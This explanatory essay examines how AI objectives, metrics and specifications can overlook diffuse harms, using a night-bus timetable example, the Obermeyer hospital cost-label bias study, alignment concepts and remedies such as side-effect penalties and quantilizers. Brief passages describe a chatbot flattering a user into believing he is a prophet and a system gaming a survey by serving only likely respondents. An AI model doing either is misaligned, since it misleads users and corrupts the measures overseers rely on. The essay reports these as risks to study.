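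A thumbs-up is a judgement of this kind. A user gives it after a reply, often based on how the reply made her feel. A purchase or an hour of scrolling is a choice, so it reveals decision utility. Such a choice can be weak evidence that a product is good for its users. The students who used TikTok every day, for example, would have paid for everyone to be off it.

Aiming for experienced utility instead, perhaps by asking users at random moments how they feel, would help with an app that people open compulsively and do not enjoy. It would not help a user who feels wonderful after a chatbot has convinced him that he is a prophet. He enjoys the conversation and would choose it again. On a hedonist view, he may be no worse off until his family or his savings are gone. To say that he is already harmed, we need a theory on which it matters whether his beliefs are true. Many people think this matters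 when they consider Nozick's experience machine.

### Errors in the other direction

Recorded harm can also be too high. The formula counts only genuine reports, but a real register contains false ones too:

recorded harm = N × n × b × r × a + F

where F is the number of false reports that the receiving body accepts. Some people invent a burglary to claim on their insurance, and groups of users sometimes report a journalist's posts together to get them removed. A platform that accepted every report would hand these people a weapon. The acceptance step exists for a good reason, even though it also loses genuine cases.

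Removing too much content also harms people. Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. That could still be a large number, since 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The percentage is also a share of everything people posted, so it doesn't measure how often a removal was a mistake.

Accidental false reports can greatly inflate survey estimates of rare harms. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has suffered a harm and reports it, and that 1% of everyone else ticks "yes" through carelessness or misunderstanding. The estimate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. The same errors would hardly change the estimate for a common experience, so Instagram's survey is more reliable for bullying than for rare harms.

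The wording of a question can also change what people report. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other gave higher speeds than those who read that they "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of the first group remembered seeing broken glass, compared with 14% of the second, though the film had shown none. Some of Instagram's questions may have had a milder version of this problem. One asked whether users had felt worse about themselves "because of" other people's posts, which suggested a cause that respondents only had to agree with.

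People may also honestly report distress when there is nothing that a company should prevent. Bejar recalls that in half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. He also recalls that 90% of the people who had posted reported content said they had not meant to upset anyone. A photo of a party can hurt a girl whose friends did not invite her. On a hedonist view, her pain lowers her welfare like any other pain, but nobody has wronged her, and deleting the photo would be unfair to her friends. Bejar's team concluded that it should offer her support without first deciding whether the photo broke a rule.

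News that distresses someone can also benefit them. A patient told that a mole may be cancerous feels worse than one told it is harmless, but if the warning is correct, she is much better off for having heard it. An AI system that treated every unhappy reaction as harm would learn to withhold such news.

The last danger is paternalism. Once we accept that people can approve of things that harm them, a developer can dismiss any inconvenient opinion by saying that users do not know what is good for them. Sharma and colleagues guard against this by measuring disempowerment against each user's own values. They accept that people often defer for good reasons, as a patient defers to a doctor, and that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to hand over decisions. A man who asks a chatbot to write a message to his landlord in a language he speaks badly has lost nothing, and coaching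 him to write it himself would be a nuisance.

But the rater in the study was another AI model, which had only the transcript and could not ask users what they valued. It may have marked some willing delegation as a problem and missed some harm to users who seemed grateful. Asking users again a month later would reveal some regret that a same-day rating cannot show. It would still miss harm to people who believe false things the chatbot told them, so someone also has to check the facts.

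Correcting a person's belief interferes with them less than overruling their choice. A chatbot can tell a frightened user that nothing she has described is evidence of surveillance, and suggest that she talk to a doctor or a friend, but let her decide whether to move house. One exception is people in immediate danger, whose safety Sharma and colleagues would put before their independence.

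## How the specification decides what the system treats as a problem

Whoever writes an AI system's specification decides, often without realising it, what the system treats as a problem by choosing whom to count, what to measure and when to raise an alarm. For example, if an AI system closes a bus route, an independent survey could find every passenger who lost their bus service, but the system would still do nothing for them if nobody had told it to use the survey.

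### A night bus under four measures

A night bus takes 40 people home from low-paid late shifts. Each pays $2 and gets home an hour sooner than they would on foot. The bus costs $300 a night to run and collects $80 in fares, so it loses $220. The city could use the same bus to meet late flights instead, which would save 15 executives an hour each. The shift workers earn $10 an hour and the executives $60.

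| Measure | Bus for 40 shift workers | Bus for 15 executives | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit at a $2 fare | −$220 | −$270 | Runs neither service |
| Time saved, valued at each rider's wage | $400 | $900 | Moves the bus to the airport |
| Hours saved, counted equally | 40 | 15 | Keeps the night line |
| Complaints received | 0 | Probably 0 | Has no reason to prefer either |

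If each shift worker has a 1% chance of complaining about the closure, then two times in three nobody will complain.

### What each choice leaves out

The second and third rows of the table measure the same journeys in different units. Valuing time by wages makes an executive's hour count six times as much as a cleaner's. British transport planners have long avoided this for commuting by using one standard value of time, whatever the traveller earns. With life satisfaction as the unit, moving the bus would raise the total only if each executive gained more than about 2.7 times what each shift worker lost.

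A system can also improve its score by changing whom it counts. Suppose the city wants to raise passengers' average satisfaction. The shift workers rate the bus 6 out of 10, and the executives would rate it 8. Moving the bus raises its average rating from 6 to 8. The shift workers are no longer passengers, so their walk home does not lower the average. To detect their loss, the city would have to keep counting everyone who used the bus before the change.

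Some losses take time to appear, and a system that evaluated the change by its first month would miss them. After a few months without the bus, ten of the shift workers might give up their jobs and each be $80 a night worse off. If the other 30 still each lose an hour worth $10, the workers' total loss rises from $400 to $1,100 a night, which is more than the executives gain even when their time is valued at their own wages.

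The baseline matters here, as it did for the closed day route. Compared with having no night buses, the airport service harms no one and helps 15 people. If the city adopts the new timetable as its baseline, moving the bus back counts as a harm to the executives.

Many systems alert a person only when a change is large. A city with 50,000 passengers a day might require a review of any change that would leave more than 1% of them without their trip. Closing the night line affects 0.08%. If the system closed a similar line every week for a year, more than 4% of passengers would lose their trip without any review.

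The designers also have to decide whether the system may weigh leaving people stranded against other gains or must never do it. Moving the bus adds $500 a night to the wage-weighted value of time saved, so a charge of $20 for each stranded worker would keep the night line open. But if the airport service could carry 30 executives, the gain would be $1,400, and the charge would have to exceed $35 to keep the line open. A constraint that nobody may lose their last bus home would keep it open in both cases.

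The system's data can also hide need. Ticket machines record who boards a bus, but not who was left at the stop because the bus was full, or who turned down a night job because they had no way home. A system that plans from ticket data therefore underestimates need where service is already poor. If it then cuts that service, fewer people can board and recorded demand falls further.

The last choice is the target variable, the outcome the system predicts or tries to improve. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where people care about things the target does not fully capture. For example, none of the night bus figures includes safety, though a woman walking home at 2 a.m. may care more about safety than about the hour.

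### A health programme that predicted cost

The best evidence on how much the choice of target variable can matter comes from American hospitals. Many run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used tools. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to its inputs, predictions and objective, and to the patients' later health records.

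The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital treated a high predicted cost as a high need for care. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

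But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Hospitals and doctors spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Whatever the cause, the software used cost to measure illness, so it rated patients who got less care as healthier. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this, because the lower costs were real.

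To measure the gap's effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a list without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the next patient in each group was equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which can't be known in advance, so a better algorithm might not reach 46.5%.

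In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but gave each a different label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who are Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
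| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, so a developer who compared them only on accuracy could have chosen any of the three.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index of predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

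Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking the same number of patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

Predicting cost made some sense, because one aim of these programmes is to save money, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten such tools also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes mainly prevent medical crises, while increasing spending on some things, such as primary care. Even a health system that wanted only to save money would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable cost instead, and that label would have raised the share of Black patients by half.

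### What researchers have found since

A health label can have the same fault as a cost label, because a count of diagnosed conditions may miss people who seldom see a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a model trained to predict a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes underestimated the risk of diabetes for every racial group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had also missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap in health would have been larger than the measured one.

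More data can make the problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why, using the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Police catch a larger share of offences there, so that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, but the prediction will be wrong if the court uses it to judge who will commit more crimes.

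In symbols, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the information already in the model and Z a further piece of information. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves the prediction of Y whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X)

have opposite signs on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), applied the idea to the hospital data. When the label was cost, leaving out some of the predictors could make a model both better at finding patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and fairer between racial groups. A developer could discover this only by checking the model against health, because every added predictor made it better at predicting cost.

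An overall check against health can also miss errors in the scores. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the cost scores into predictions of illness, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They detected no error across all patients. But the scores understated illness in the sickest groups, which made up about a third of the yearly patient records, and overstated it in the others, so the errors cancelled out.

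Black patients were over-represented in the third of patients whose illness the scores understated. Within that third, the errors also differed between Black and White patients. Correcting the scores of all very sick patients would address the over-representation but would leave the part of the racial gap caused by those differing errors.

Other researchers have mostly supported the original result. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that how well cost indicated health depended on whether patients were enrolled in the programme, but concluded that this was unlikely to have affected the main findings. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* measured how differently a model learns from Black and White patients' data. Among high-risk patients, it found a difference when the label was cost but no detectable difference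 when the label was chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients.

### Direct and social alignment

The hospital software and the night bus system could fail in different ways. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to other people. A system is socially aligned if it pursues society's broader goals and accounts for the welfare of everyone it affects.

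In one example, a developer called Mark trains a recommendation system to maximise engagement, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system a narrower goal than his own. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

A hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients had a direct alignment problem, so it had its own reasons to change the label. When a private bus company wants only profit and its system cuts the night line, the system is doing what the company wants, so better engineering would not help the shift workers. They would need a subsidy, a law or enough public pressure to change the company's behavior.

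Social alignment allows a system to cause some losses to others. Korinek and Balwit accept that a company's AI may take customers from a competitor, because society allows competition within the law. They also accept that people will never agree on a complete ranking of outcomes, for the reasons Arrow gave, so they ask only that a system's choices not contradict the rankings people generally agree on.

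Most people might agree that nobody should lose their last bus home without warning, but disagree about whether 40 hours for shift workers are worth more than 15 for executives. If so, either timetable would be socially aligned as long as the workers were warned.

This is a realistic standard, but it gives little protection against diffuse harm. People cannot have agreed about a loss that nobody has noticed, so a system that causes one may not contradict any ranking they share. Korinek and Balwit, like Smuha, would require impact assessments, and they would then write new rules where the assessments show a need. They give the example that when surveillance took a lot of labour, governments watched only a few suspects, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. With AI, surveillance takes little labour, so such a law is no longer redundant.

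They also argue that some rules should apply directly to AI systems as well as to the companies that run them. If every lending program must be unbiased, an unethical bank has less opportunity to discriminate. An inspector can also test a program for bias more easily than the separate decisions of many loan officers.

### What developers' rules say about third parties

Developers already write their own rules for their models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three goals: making models useful to developers and users, preventing "serious harm to users or others", and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Because these goals can conflict, the document specifies whose instructions take priority.

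"Others" includes third parties, but the word "serious" sets a threshold, and an hour's walk for 40 people probably falls below it. OpenAI deals with wider effects on society partly outside the model's rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns dangerous capabilities to a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, and social disruption to a programme called "AI resilience".

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 covers people outside the conversation in more detail. It compares Claude, Anthropic's model, to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they have consented to the risk. Claude should also not help damage the structures a society depends on, such as checks on power and people's ability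 to reason for themselves. But under the constitution, Claude has much more responsibility for not causing harm itself than for preventing harm that nobody has asked it to address.

Suppose a transport planner asks either company's model for the timetable that saves the most time, with each rider's time valued at their wage. Anthropic's list gives the model more reason to consider the shift workers, but it assigns no weights, so it does not determine whether the model should refuse, object or do the work. The most useful response would probably be to write the timetable and tell the planner that 40 people would have to walk home. Neither document guarantees that response, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

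Written rules can also fail in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that ban members of a minority for using a slur that the group has reclaimed. A developer can add an exception once people object, but the people left worse off by a timetable that a model helped produce do not use the model and may never learn that it was involved.

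### Remedies

With a hard constraint in the night bus case, the council can see that it gives up $500 a night in wage-weighted time to guarantee a bus home. O'Neill and colleagues favour caps on total resource use because people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing more, and a cap limits total use even when they do. But a system may satisfy the wording of a constraint without serving its purpose. For example, a bus at five past midnight meets a rule requiring one after midnight but is useless to someone whose shift ends at two.

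Side-effect penalties are meant to protect things that nobody thought to list. In a version that Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, the system's score for an action a is roughly

R(a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here R(a) is the reward for the main task, λ sets the penalty's strength, and Qᵢ is how well the system could still achieve some other goal i after acting or after doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, agents with this penalty avoided irreversible damage, such as pushing a box into a corner, even when the other goals were random. But the city can easily move a bus back, so the penalty for moving it might be tiny. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as giving an estate its first bus.

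A satisficing system, which accepts any option that is good enough, may still choose the airport, because both services would pass a threshold of $400 in time saved. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise version called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of the options that a trusted planner might choose. If the planner would choose a disastrous option once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000. This method limits strange and extreme choices, but cutting a poor neighbourhood's bus may be an ordinary choice for a human planner.

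If the city keeps several objectives separate, the system can discard any timetable that another timetable beats on every measure, and let officials choose among the rest. This narrows the choice less as the number of measures grows. Among 1,000 timetables whose scores on the measures are unrelated, an average of seven or eight remain with two measures, and about 157 with five. Officials then need to weight the measures or have a system recommend a timetable.

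A system can also be uncertain about its objective. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the city wanting to value time by wages, and a 40% probability to the city wanting to value everyone's hour at $20. The expected value is $560 for the night line and $660 for the airport service, so without consulting the city, the system would move the bus. Consulting the city first would raise the expected value to $860, because the system would then choose correctly in either case. Consulting is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $200.

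The benefit of asking shrinks as the system becomes more confident. At 99% confidence in wage-weighted time, the answer is worth only $5, and a system that is wrongly confident will not ask. The system also will not ask about safety if neither of its possible objectives includes safety. When it does ask, it will probably ask city officials, who do not ride the night bus, rather than the riders.

Shift workers could tell the planners about safety if they helped write the specification. They might also propose options the planners had not considered, such as a cheaper minibus or a later departure. But people on late shifts may be asleep or at work when the council meets, and those who attend may not be typical. The council also has to decide who votes, because a ballot of the 55 possible riders would probably keep the night line, while a ballot of everyone who pays for the subsidy might close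 it. If the council has already chosen to value time by wages, consultation will change little unless the workers can reopen that choice.

After the change, somebody independent of the operator could survey people about harm, so that the city does not depend on complaints. An ordinary survey would be too small, because in a city of 200,000, a random sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of including none of the 40 shift workers. The surveyors would need to find those workers, perhaps through ticket records or their employers, and ask them again several months later about their jobs. The survey results also have to stay out of the system's objective. If good answers raised the system's score, it might improve the service only for the people it predicted would be surveyed.
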